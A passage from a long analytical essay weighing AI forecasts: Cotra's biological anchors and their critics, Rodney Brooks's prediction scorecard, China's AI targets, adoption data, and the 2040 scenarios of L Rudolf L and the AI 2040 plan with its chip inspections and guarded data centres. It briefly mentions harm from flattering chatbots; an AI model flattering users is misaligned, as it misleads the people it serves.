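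Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected total growth of 3.6 times a year, but he gives the same figure for the measured growth of physical computing power alone. Cotra's doubling times together imply total growth of about 2.4 times a year, close to the 2.5 that *Takeoff Speeds Update* gives for Davidson's original model.

Alexander also says that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers, which "matches the current vibes". Those numbers account for only part of the change in date. Crox found that faster growth in computing and algorithms moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. He also assumed that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Working up from there, he estimated that full automation would need 2 × 10³² operations of effective compute instead of the original 10³⁶. The two changes together gave 2028.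 His three scenarios, which allow for spending to slow down, had a mean of 2030.

Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with evidence. The agreement with other forecasts therefore supports the method less than it seems to, because it depends on both better measurements and a new guess about the requirement.

### Where the figure for algorithms came from

Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each was as accurate as AlexNet, the best-known model of 2012. The most efficient model of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. The computation needed had therefore halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain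 of about 68% a year.

She then slowed this rate to a halving every two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on improving image recognition, but not on improving transformative AI, because nobody had built it. She also thought progress might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected some readers to choose a faster rate instead.

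Over ten years, progress of 30% a year gives 1.1 orders of magnitude, 68% gives 2.3 and 200% gives 4.8. Cotra's adjustment therefore explains about a third of the error, and the choice of evidence explains the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements.

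Newer evidence was available by 2022. A reader of Cotra's update asked whether she still assumed a doubling every two and a half years, because he had heard that recent data suggested one year. Davidson's summary also gives a doubling time of roughly one year for software.

The next table applies each estimate to the medium-horizon example, again without limits.

| Basis | Gain per year | First affordable year |
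|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 30% | 2044 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 68% | 2039 |
| Data mentioned in 2022 | 100% | 2037 |
| Epoch AI's later estimate | 200% | 2033 |

Today's figure of 200% could also be wrong. To measure algorithmic progress, researchers choose a level of performance on a test and compare how much computation old and new methods need to reach it, so the result depends on the level and test they choose. Cotra's worry about tests that researchers can work on directly still applies, because companies train their models to do well on benchmarks. The rate may also change. It could fall if companies can't keep hiring more researchers, or rise if AI does more of the research, as METR thinks is happening at Anthropic.

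### Do the anchors say anything about what AI needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the method. He didn't think the amount of computation a machine needs could be estimated from the amount used by brains or evolution. He also argued that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, making the calculation irrelevant.

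Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with critics about most of its specific weaknesses. He saw the anchors as limits on a plausible date. He argued that if evolution produced intelligence by blind trial and error, repeating all its computation should be more than enough to produce it again.

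But that upper limit may not hold. Lin, in *Biological Anchors external review*, pointed out that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that is small enough to search and contains one capable of reaching AGI. Organisms also evolved in an environment the size of a planet, so other critics tried to add the computation needed to simulate an environment. Their totals ranged from hardly more than Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations to 10⁶⁰ for a simulation of every molecule on Earth.

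Alexander thinks the evidence so far supports Cotra over Yudkowsky on one point, because AI has improved fairly smoothly with more computation and no new approach has replaced deep learning. Yudkowsky was right to expect a date earlier than 2050. Neither observation tests the anchors themselves, because nobody yet knows how much computation transformative AI takes.

The lifetime anchor is a partial exception. If algorithms have improved threefold every year since 2020, they are now about 730 times as efficient. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly three times the size of Grok-2's in 2024, would then match one of about 7 × 10²⁸ operations with 2020 algorithms. That is above the anchor's median of 10²⁸, yet AI has not had an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra was probably right to give this anchor a weight of only 5%.

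Alexander also uses METR's time horizons to rule out some of the horizon anchors, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours. But METR tests finished models, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word, with feedback after every word, may still be able to do programming tasks that take people hours. If so, today's models are evidence that short training examples can prepare a model for longer tasks than Cotra expected, which would lower the requirement.

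### Does the answer come from the weights?

The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, or 34 years at the example's slower pace of about 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. Using only the short-horizon anchor gives a date 13 years earlier than using only the long-horizon one. Cotra set the weights by judgement. In an April 2020 review, the economist David Roodman criticised mainly this "ecumenical" approach of giving some credence to every anchor (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*).

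Alexander replies that the weights matter less than they seem to. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and using only a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same result. This shows that the average is stable, though it could still be wrong.

Other people have used very different inputs in the model. Kokotajlo recalls adjusting Cotra's spreadsheet to match his own views and getting a median of about 2030. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* replaces some of the inputs with superforecasters' estimates from the 2022 tournament, which lowers the chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 from 46% to about 20%. It keeps Cotra's estimates of the computation required, which it calls "a very important driver of model outputs".

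One critic asked Kokotajlo why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050. He answered that he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* compared Cotra's framework to a climate model, arguing that it assumes very little. For example, someone who thinks data is scarcer than computing power can enter a higher requirement. That makes the framework useful for finding where two people disagree, but the more inputs it can accommodate, the less its answer counts as independent evidence for a date.

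A commenter on Astral Codex Ten observed that in her 2022 update Cotra made about five changes that brought her forecast date forward, but none of them simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, the input that turned out to be furthest off.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, made a more practical criticism. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the fall in hardware prices. Cotra let readers change these values, but her published probabilities didn't include her uncertainty about them, and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. In the medium-horizon example, letting the algorithmic gain vary between 30% and 200% a year would by itself have produced dates ranging from 2033 to 2044.

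## Predictions of deployment: Rodney Brooks's scorecard and China's staged targets

Cotra's calculation ends when a company can afford to train transformative AI, so it leaves out the time people would then take to build products from the AI and use them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has been forecasting that later stage since January 1, 2018, when he published predictions with dates for cars, robots, AI and space travel. He promised to review them every January until 2050.

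Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, and now has a company that makes warehouse robots. In the original post, he argued that people underestimate how long adoption takes after a successful demonstration. One of his examples is IPv6, a 1996 standard that gives the internet far more addresses. By the end of 2017, it carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the type. Under his own rules of thumb, everyone would have been using it by about 2010.

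### "No earlier than", "by" and "not in my lifetime"

Brooks dates his predictions with three labels. "NET 2028" means something will happen no earlier than 2028, and "BY 2028" means it will happen by then. "NIML", or "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date.

A NET prediction is much easier to get right than a window. "NET 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, so a forecaster could get a perfect score by choosing dates that are far too early. Only one of Brooks's 18 predictions about cars has a BY date.

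But his dates contradicted what many people were saying at the time. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. After 2017, Elon Musk promised that Tesla would have a million robotaxis in 2020. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) put the actual number at zero.

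Brooks doesn't always use the NET ("no earlier than") label strictly. In his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (summer 2026), he says that his NET 2030 and NET 2035 dates for household robots are "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated one. By his own definition, a delay can't make a NET date wrong. He seems to treat his NET dates partly as guesses about when things will happen, and he admits that many of those guesses were too early.

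| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops | NET 2022 | Right, because current services have remote helpers |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Right, called early |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major city | NET 2032 | Open: Waymo's service looks like this but doesn't count |
| A city reserves a large area for driverless cars | NET 2027, BY 2031 | NET date right, called early; BY date in "grave danger" |
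| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Right, called early: the share was under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot helps elderly people with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | Right, called early: no robot does even one reliably |
| Robots carry packages from a vehicle into the house | Demonstration NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | Right, called early |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
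| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right: large language models |
| A conversational agent with long-term context and no repetitive patterns | Demonstration NET 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic |

The early calls are reasonable. Waymo, Google's sister company, ran driverless taxis in five US cities at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. It would then have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove Brooks wrong about 50 cities.

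The one discrepancy in his tables is the date of the first prediction, which is NET 2022 in the 2018 post and the 2019 and 2021 reviews, but NET 2021 in both 2026 reviews. He says he has never changed the dates. The difference looks like a copying mistake and doesn't affect his verdict.

### Do Waymo's taxis count as driverless?

Brooks's record on taxis depends on what "driverless" means. In his first review, Brooks (2019) said it meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". He set this condition before any company was running a taxi service without a driver on board, so he didn't add it to rescue a failed prediction.

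But Waymo's helpers don't drive the cars. Remote staff answer queries from a car's software or instruct it, for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers close doors that passengers have left open. Brooks accepts that this is different from a person driving, but still refuses to call the service driverless. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the standard levels of driving automation, distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance and allows assistance in driverless operation. Brooks has therefore gone from excluding remote operation to excluding almost any remote help.

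The amount of human help also matters. In 2021 Brooks suspected that Waymo might have one overseer for every car, because the company wouldn't say otherwise. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that staff couldn't keep up and stationary cars blocked intersections. The backlog showed that the cars still depended on people in unusual conditions and that Waymo had far fewer helpers than cars. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The figure is Waymo's own, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are secretly driving the cars.

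Brooks now accepts remote help in his prediction about 50 cities, which makes that prediction easier to disprove. If he applied the same rule to the NET 2032 prediction, it would have failed about eight years early, since he wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this". The first prediction in the table might also have failed. Waymo opened a service with no driver on board to the public in October 2020, although it was in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, rather than in a major city.

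Brooks has one better reason not to count Waymo's San Francisco service. Under his prediction, passengers can choose any pick-up and drop-off point, but Waymo often chooses for them. In the summer of 2026, a car dropped him away from his house even after he had spent more than 20 minutes with customer support. The prediction is still better scored as a miss, because few people who read "NET 2032" (no earlier than 2032) in 2018 would have expected passengers to be riding around San Francisco in 2024 with nobody in the driver's seat.

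Brooks has been much more accurate about how slowly the taxis would spread. By an outside estimate, Waymo had about 1,800 vehicles in its five cities in August 2025. A year later the company had a licence for about 4,000 in San Francisco alone, still a small number compared with the city's other cars. In May 2026 Waymo pulled back from motorway driving after several safety incidents.

### Did Brooks predict language models?

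In his January 2026 review, Brooks also claims credit for predicting that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models fit the dates, and he correctly said that researchers would already have published the main ideas. But language models are a form of deep learning, and Brooks describes them in the review as built on deep neural networks with many more layers.

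Under the original post, a reader called Yann objected that deep learning would not go away. Brooks replied, years before ChatGPT, that he meant only that the hype would move to "a new poster child". Half credit seems fair, because he was right in that sense but wrong on the more natural reading of "beyond deep learning".

Brooks admits that he didn't foresee which technology would be the next big thing. In his review of 2020 he listed GPT-3, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT's first model, among that year's "overhyped stupidities". Two years later he thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

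Brooks also wrote in the 2018 post that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning separate systems for separate tasks. The claim has no date, so it isn't in his tables. It now looks wrong, because people use the same language model to write essays, fix software and prove theorems.

Brooks may have graded his prediction about conversational agents too harshly. He marked it too optimistic because language models have no lasting memory beyond the text they are given. But since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations. That is at least a basic form of long-term context, and it arrived in the year he named. Brooks wants something closer to human memory, with models that keep updating as they learn, but his 2018 wording didn't require that.

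### China's plans for 2020 to 2035

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, has published the clearest official division of AI's future into periods. Its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 and its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 each have three stages.

| Plan | Year | Aim | Number attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2020 | Keep pace with the world's leaders | Core AI industry above 150 billion yuan, related industries above 1 trillion |
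| 2017 | 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Above 400 billion and 5 trillion |
| 2017 | 2030 | Be the world's main centre of AI innovation | Above 1 trillion and 10 trillion |
| AI Plus | 2027 | Integrate AI deeply into six areas, including science, industry and public services | Use of intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications above 70% |
| AI Plus | 2030 | Make AI an important source of growth | Above 90% |
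| AI Plus | 2035 | Enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and society" | None |

These are targets, so they don't show what Chinese officials thought would probably happen. A government can set a high target to make ministries and provinces work harder, or a low one to be sure of announcing success. A missed target, unlike a missed forecast, may still have served its purpose. The government also judges whether it has met its own targets, as OpenAI does with its "research intern".

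China met its 2020 target for the core AI industry, according to published figures. The research firm iResearch estimated the core industry at about 151 billion yuan. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, estimated the AI industry at about 303 billion, but the two organisations counted different things. iResearch's estimate for related industries was roughly 570 billion yuan, far below the target of 1 trillion.

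The industry ministry reported a core AI industry of more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025, three times the target for that year and above the target for 2030. The 2017 targets implied growth of about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025. If the ministry's figure is comparable with those targets, the planners greatly underestimated the industry. But officials can reach a much higher total by counting more companies as part of the "core", and the original plan doesn't define the core precisely enough to rule this out.

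The aims without numbers are harder to judge. In 2020 Chinese companies were among the leaders in facial recognition, but the most capable language model, GPT-3, was American. By 2025 China led in open-weight models, which arguably met the aim of leading in "some technologies and applications", although the best private models were still American.

The AI Plus percentages are less precise than they look. The guidelines don't say whether a 70% rate means 70% of people, companies or devices. They also leave open what counts as adoption. In a town of 100 adults, 90 might own a phone with AI features, 45 might have used a chatbot in the past six months and 10 might use an AI agent at work. The town's adoption rate could be 90%, 45% or 10%, depending on which of these is counted.

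One available measure is the share of people who use generative AI. The China Internet Network Information Center, which surveys internet use, counted 602 million users in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, up from 249 million a year earlier. Reaching 70% by the end of 2027 would take another 27 percentage points in two years. The share rose by about 25 points in 2025 alone, so the target looks achievable on this measure. The target would be much harder to reach if it means regular use of AI agents, and nobody outside the government can say which measure would count.

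### Why use may trail ability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but people don't treat as a separate species. They expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades, because a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes how people work.

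Narayanan illustrates the stages in a slide presentation with an example from programming:

- **Invention** produces a method or capability, such as large language models. Researchers can move fast here, but they tend to crowd around the same popular ideas, and a high benchmark score doesn't show that a model is useful.
- **Product development** turns the method into something like an AI code editor. Developers have to make it reliable enough for real work. Where mistakes can kill, they have to gather experience gradually, as Waymo did over many years of test driving.
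- **Early adoption** begins when individuals start making simple apps with AI. They need time to learn what the tool is good for and when to distrust it.
- **Adaptation** is the change in organisations, habits and laws that brings most of the benefit. In Narayanan's example, people end up with software tailored to each of them.

Electricity shows why the last stage can be slow. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, a change that took about 40 years.

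In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks allows ten to twenty years for a research idea to reach a solid demonstration, and typically at least another twenty for software to spread widely. He says reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of large-scale use. When a reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter, Brooks accused the reader of making the "this time is different" mistake but offered no data on the question.

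A critical essay on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. The objection is logically sound, because in *AI 2027*, too, ordinary life changes slowly until AI takes over AI research. Slow adoption in the early years therefore doesn't show which view is right, but it does matter for forecasts of AI use before any such takeover.

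Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can forecast the social effects of AI from its abilities. In a September 2025 guide to their thesis, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they note that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers. They add that the election manipulation many had predicted had not happened. Kokotajlo made the same mistake about propaganda in his 2021 scenario.

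### American firms and ChatGPT

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked about using AI to produce goods or services, and the share that said yes rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, including marketing and accounting, and the share jumped to about 18%. Most of that jump came from the new wording, so a graph that joins the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

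*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that, on the new question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, half of firms would be using AI in about 2031. That is fairly slow, given that a firm counts as a user if one employee uses a chatbot to draft adverts. But the survey gives a shop with five staff the same weight as a company with 50,000, so large companies can adopt AI widely without changing the share much.

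Brooks's figure of twenty years for software to spread widely is clearly wrong for ChatGPT, at least if spreading widely means having many users. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, a year after launch, and 800 million in October 2025. People already owned the phones and computers they needed, and they could try ChatGPT for free.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the number of users is a poor measure of how much they use a technology. Their 2025 essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but only for an estimated 0.5–3.5% of working hours. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI staff and outside economists, reports that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. That is about 26 messages per user a week, or fewer than four a day, which also suggests that most people use ChatGPT occasionally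 and haven't rebuilt their work around it.

### Coding agents and the reply

Professional programmers quickly rebuilt much of their work around coding agents. Claude Code, now one of the leading agents, came out in February 2025, and by May 2026 Claude wrote most of Anthropic's merged code. Use also spread well beyond the companies that specialise in AI. In April 2026 the engineer Steve Yegge claimed that Google was falling behind in using such tools. Addy Osmani of Google replied, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used coding agents every week. Weekly use can mean one small task, so this doesn't fully answer Yegge, but reaching 40,000 engineers in little more than a year is still fast.

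Henley, summarising a study of Microsoft's introduction of two coding agents in early 2026, reports that a developer's odds of trying one of the tools were 54% higher if at least a quarter of the people who reviewed their code had recently used it. For someone who otherwise had a 20% chance, that means about 28%. Managers had an even larger effect. This supports the idea that adoption depends on people learning from each other, but not that such learning has to take decades. However, developers who work together may also adopt a tool at the same time because it suits their project.

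In June, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) replied to the evidence from programming in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They call adoption there "exceptionally rapid" but deny that it leads to mass layoffs once AI passes some level of ability. They describe software work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code and delivering a working product. They say AI mainly speeds up the middle layer, and argue that better models alone will not be enough to automate the other two.

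In an invented example, writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 60% + 4%, or 64%, of its original time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 60%, so engineers would finish at most 1.67 times as many projects in the same time. Whether companies would then need fewer engineers depends on how much more software their customers want.

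The reply is a good explanation of why rapid adoption hasn't left software companies without staff, but coding agents cast doubt on a different claim. Individuals and firms took up this tool within about a year, so early adoption can be fast even in professional work. Programming is an unusually easy case because computers can test the results, few regulations restrict it, and the people who build the tools also use them. Adoption in hospitals and courts will probably be slower.

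The argument about layoffs also assumes that AI stays in the middle layer, writing code while people do the deciding and delivering. OpenAI's staff still set its research priorities in August 2026, which is consistent with this assumption so far. Cotra's January forecast about a company dismissing all its technical staff tests it more directly. If a company could do that without losing much speed, AI would be deciding and delivering too, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the profession they chose as their test.

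## Scenarios that run to 2040

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's largest economic effects will take decades, many organisations will still be adapting to AI in 2040. Two detailed scenarios describe far more change in the 2030s. L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) is a continuous story in three parts, first published on his blog. *AI 2040: Plan A* is the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence.

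### A History of the Future: 2025 to 2027

Rudolf's story names specific companies, model releases and prices. In the first part, AI agents work inconsistently in 2025, but programming changes quickly because a computer can check the results. By 2027 a simple app costs a few dollars to make. OpenAI releases a model in late 2026 that many people in Silicon Valley call AGI, although it is still unreliable on long tasks. Companies mostly stop hiring juniors rather than dismiss staff, partly because managers want to keep their teams large. In Washington and Beijing, concern about national security displaces concern about safety.

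Rudolf was writing in early 2025, so some of his claims can already be checked:

| Claim | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025–26 | Right: AI reached that standard in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem | 2025–26 | Open: OpenAI claimed one in September 2026 |
| Code generation looks solved | 2026 | Mostly right at AI companies: Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May |
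| Software is so abundant that students rebuild Windows in a month | 2026 | Too fast: AI raised software releases by only about 30% |
| Open models stay within a year of the best private ones | 2025–27 | Right so far, by most estimates |
| The US stops Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China | 2025 | Half right: it did so in April and reversed the decision that summer |
| Investors lose enthusiasm for AI software | Late 2026 | Open, with no sign of it by early autumn |

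The Olympiad prediction was fairly safe, because Google's systems had reached the silver-medal standard in 2024. The Millennium Prize prediction was much bolder. If OpenAI's proof is correct, Rudolf named the wrong company but came much closer to the date than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

He probably underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. In his story, Anthropic's models make its staff 60% more productive by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project estimated in November that AI had raised the company's overall rate of progress by about 70%, which requires a much larger gain in productivity.

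### 2027 to 2030

In the second part, OpenAI charges $500 a month for a model that does much of an office worker's job without help. Anthropic's best model is almost a complete AI researcher in 2027, and a year later the company's AI is superhuman at coding, mathematics and AI research. Progress doesn't explode, because experiments still need expensive computing power and the AI is no better than people at judging which experiments are worth running.

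In this scenario, cheap programming ruins the software business because any successful product attracts a hundred copies. Investors instead pay many AI agents to start tiny companies, such as one that helps a dozen Brazilian schools get competing bids for their lunches. Ambitious founders move into robotics, and OpenAI delivers about 15,000 household robots in 2029.

American Democrats want laws that keep humans involved in company and government decisions. Critics say people would just approve whatever the AI decided and collect a salary. Some supporters reply that they intend this, as a gentle way to move towards a basic income. The European Union passes a mild version of these laws in 2028, while China sells its AI censorship system to other governments.

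Readers mostly argued about the scenario's speed. One calculated that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the automation of research that Rudolf describes. Another thought that AI progress in the scenario mysteriously slowed down around 2030. Rudolf answered that the AI keeps getting more intelligent, but people don't notice because by then hardly anything is limited by a lack of intelligence.

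### The 2030s

By the early 2030s in Rudolf's story, many office workers spend a few hours a day approving AI decisions and the rest of the workday chatting or looking at their phones. The American economy grows by 5% a year, which is fast by historical standards but not explosive. People still choose strategies, because AI is only about as good as they are at long tasks with no clear measure of success.

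In the scenario, factories in 2033 ship 40 million humanoid robots, which do the work of about 80 million people because they can work longer hours. By 2040 robots do the work of 4.5 trillion people, and manufacturing output is more than a thousand times that of 2025.

The scenario's political milestones are also specific. In 2033 the US passes a law that gives local owners licences to run robot businesses. A man in Prescott, Arizona, can borrow money to buy ten plumbing robots and call himself a small-business owner, although AI runs the whole business. India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots and neural networks. North Korea's rulers, who no longer need workers or soldiers, let much of the population starve. In 2037 the US and China fire weapons at each other's factories on Mars, but before the weapons hit, AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system.

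In this scenario, AI generally does what its owners ask and never rebels, but by 2040 the owners no longer understand the economy they own. Medicine can cure every disease, yet governments struggle to spend even 1% of their resources on people, who contribute almost nothing to national power.

The main dispute is again over the growth rate. In Rudolf's scenario, robot factories cover Mars by 2055. One reader calculated that a square mile of factories would need about 25 doublings to cover the planet. At one doubling a year, that takes 25 years, so Rudolf's date is reasonable for technology slightly better than today's. But the reader expected superhuman AI to invent machines that multiply more like algae, doubling in a week or less, which would cover Mars in less than six months.

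### AI 2040: Plan A, period by period

Thomas Larsen, *AI 2040*'s first-listed author, told Axios that the aim was to spread AI development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The most detailed short summary is *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040* but isn't listed as an author.

In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause the training of new models, declare their chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and many of the others can be traced through sales records. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. As a safeguard in *A short summary of AI 2040*, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the US builds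 its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to stop the other from taking them.

In the early 2030s, companies resume training, but they must publish their research and keep their models below a capability limit that both countries raise together. As AI takes over most office jobs, the US starts paying everyone a "citizen's dividend", worth $25,000 a year in 2033.

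In the mid-2030s, AI development pauses at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Millions, then billions, of AI systems work in guarded data centres, many of them researching how to make more powerful AI safe. The economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. Today about half of all Americans, including children and pensioners, have paid work.

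Around 2040, once researchers are certain the AI can be trusted, governments give it the final say over nuclear weapons and similar dangers, and superintelligence follows. Politicians continue to make ordinary policy.

Growth is very fast for a plan to slow down. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quoted a footnote in which the world economy grows about 200-fold in the 2030s. That is an average of 70% a year, or one doubling every 16 months. The dividend rises even faster, to $1.6 million in 2035, which is 64 times its level two years earlier. The government ties it to computing power, and the dollar amounts are adjusted for extreme falls in the prices of other goods, so they are hard to compare with a salary today.

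### What the authors expect and what they propose

The AI Futures Project calls the plan's implementation a recommendation and the effects that follow predictions. In practice there are more than two kinds of claim:

| Part of *AI 2040* | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years | Forecast |
| Superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing | Assumption that gives the story definite dates |
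| The US seeks a deal and makes good decisions throughout | Proposal |
| China accepts the deal | Forecast of its response to the proposal |
| A secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would take over ten years to become decisive | Forecast |
| The economy grows about 200-fold and most jobs disappear | Forecast, if governments carry out the plan |
| Superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Partly a storytelling choice |

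The group thinks China would accept because it shares some American worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The group also gives three reasons for a delay of about ten years: arms-control treaties tend to collapse eventually, hidden chips become more dangerous with time, and better technology will let people train dangerous AI on less hardware. These reasons don't establish 2040 as the exact date. Alexander says superintelligence comes so soon after the handover only "for narrative flow", and that if the trusted AI asked for time until 2100, people should agree.

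The default date of 2030 already looks late by the authors' own estimates. In November 2026 they estimated a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. On the plan's default path, superintelligence comes two months after TED-AI. If both estimates are right, it could arrive in early 2028, and a deal signed in 2029 would be too late. Governments would have to start work on the monitoring technology almost immediately.

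Politics could also make the plan fail. A reader, Tóth Csaba, objected that the scenario seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they must settle with China. He said most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues. He also thought a frightened government might take over the AI companies. The treaty is also risky because it encourages countries to build huge data centres. If it collapsed and nobody destroyed them, the race could resume faster than before. Larsen accepts that building them makes sense only if secret projects are a serious threat and both the inspections and the arrangements for destruction are reliable.

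### A slower 2040

*Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, collects very different views of that year. Klaus Bruhn Jensen, a professor of communications in Copenhagen, expects AI to have changed daily life and economic and political institutions by 2040 about as much as the internet did between the 1990s and the 2020s. People would find information, deal with each other and act at a distance in new ways, but they would still have jobs, and governments would still be in charge.

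Axel Bruns, a professor of digital media in Brisbane, calls superintelligence that could destroy humanity "a convenient fiction" that AI companies promote to create hype. He expects language models to spread like 3D printers, with many suppliers and little oversight, and to replace many professions. In his 2040 scenario, people still shape the technology more than it shapes them.

The economy grows far faster in *AI 2040* than in these accounts. It gets 200 times bigger in ten years under the plan, while an economy that grows by 3% a year gets about a third bigger. Jensen gives no growth rate, but the internet never made the economy come close to doubling every year.

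The answers in the study mix forecasts, assumptions and hopes, so averaging them would make little sense, and they don't show that most experts expect slow change by 2040. Seth Herd, who works on AI safety, told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that he expected self-improving AGI within three to 15 years. He answered the question about 2040 as if such AGI wouldn't have arrived by then, but still foresaw immense job losses. An anonymous researcher quoted in the center's *Briefer responses tied to the primary research question* expected humanity to be extinct by 2040. In the center's *AI's Impact by 2040, Theme 5*, the futurist Jerome Glenn described an ideal in which people are only beginning to move from an economy based on jobs to one based on self-fulfilment.

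### Following a two-year error

A small mistake early in a long scenario can become very large by the end. In Rudolf's story, Anthropic has AI that is superhuman at AI research in 2028. The table shows what would change if this happened in 2030 instead and everything after it were also two years late. It uses his figures for total robot labour, measured by the number of human workers needed to do the same work.

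| Year | Rudolf's scenario | Two years late | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 15 billion workers | 1 billion | 15 times |
| 2038 | 90 billion | 3 billion | 30 times |
| 2039 | 600 billion | 15 billion | 40 times |
| 2040 | 4.5 trillion | 90 billion | 50 times |

The delay is the same in every row, but the error increases because growth keeps getting faster. With a population of nine billion, the original forecast for 2040 gives 500 robot workers per person, and the delayed one gives ten. Under both forecasts, robots will have transformed the economy by then, but the amount of electricity needed would be very different.

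In reality the delay might shrink along the way, for example if robot makers were mostly waiting for factories and training data. It might also change later events. In Rudolf's scenario, robots replace about 100,000 workers in the months before the 2032 presidential election. The Republicans narrowly win and then introduce the robot licences. If the robots came two years later, those workers would still have their jobs on election day. The Democrats might win and require human involvement instead, and the US might build robots more slowly than China. In that case, moving all the dates by two years would no longer correct the forecast.

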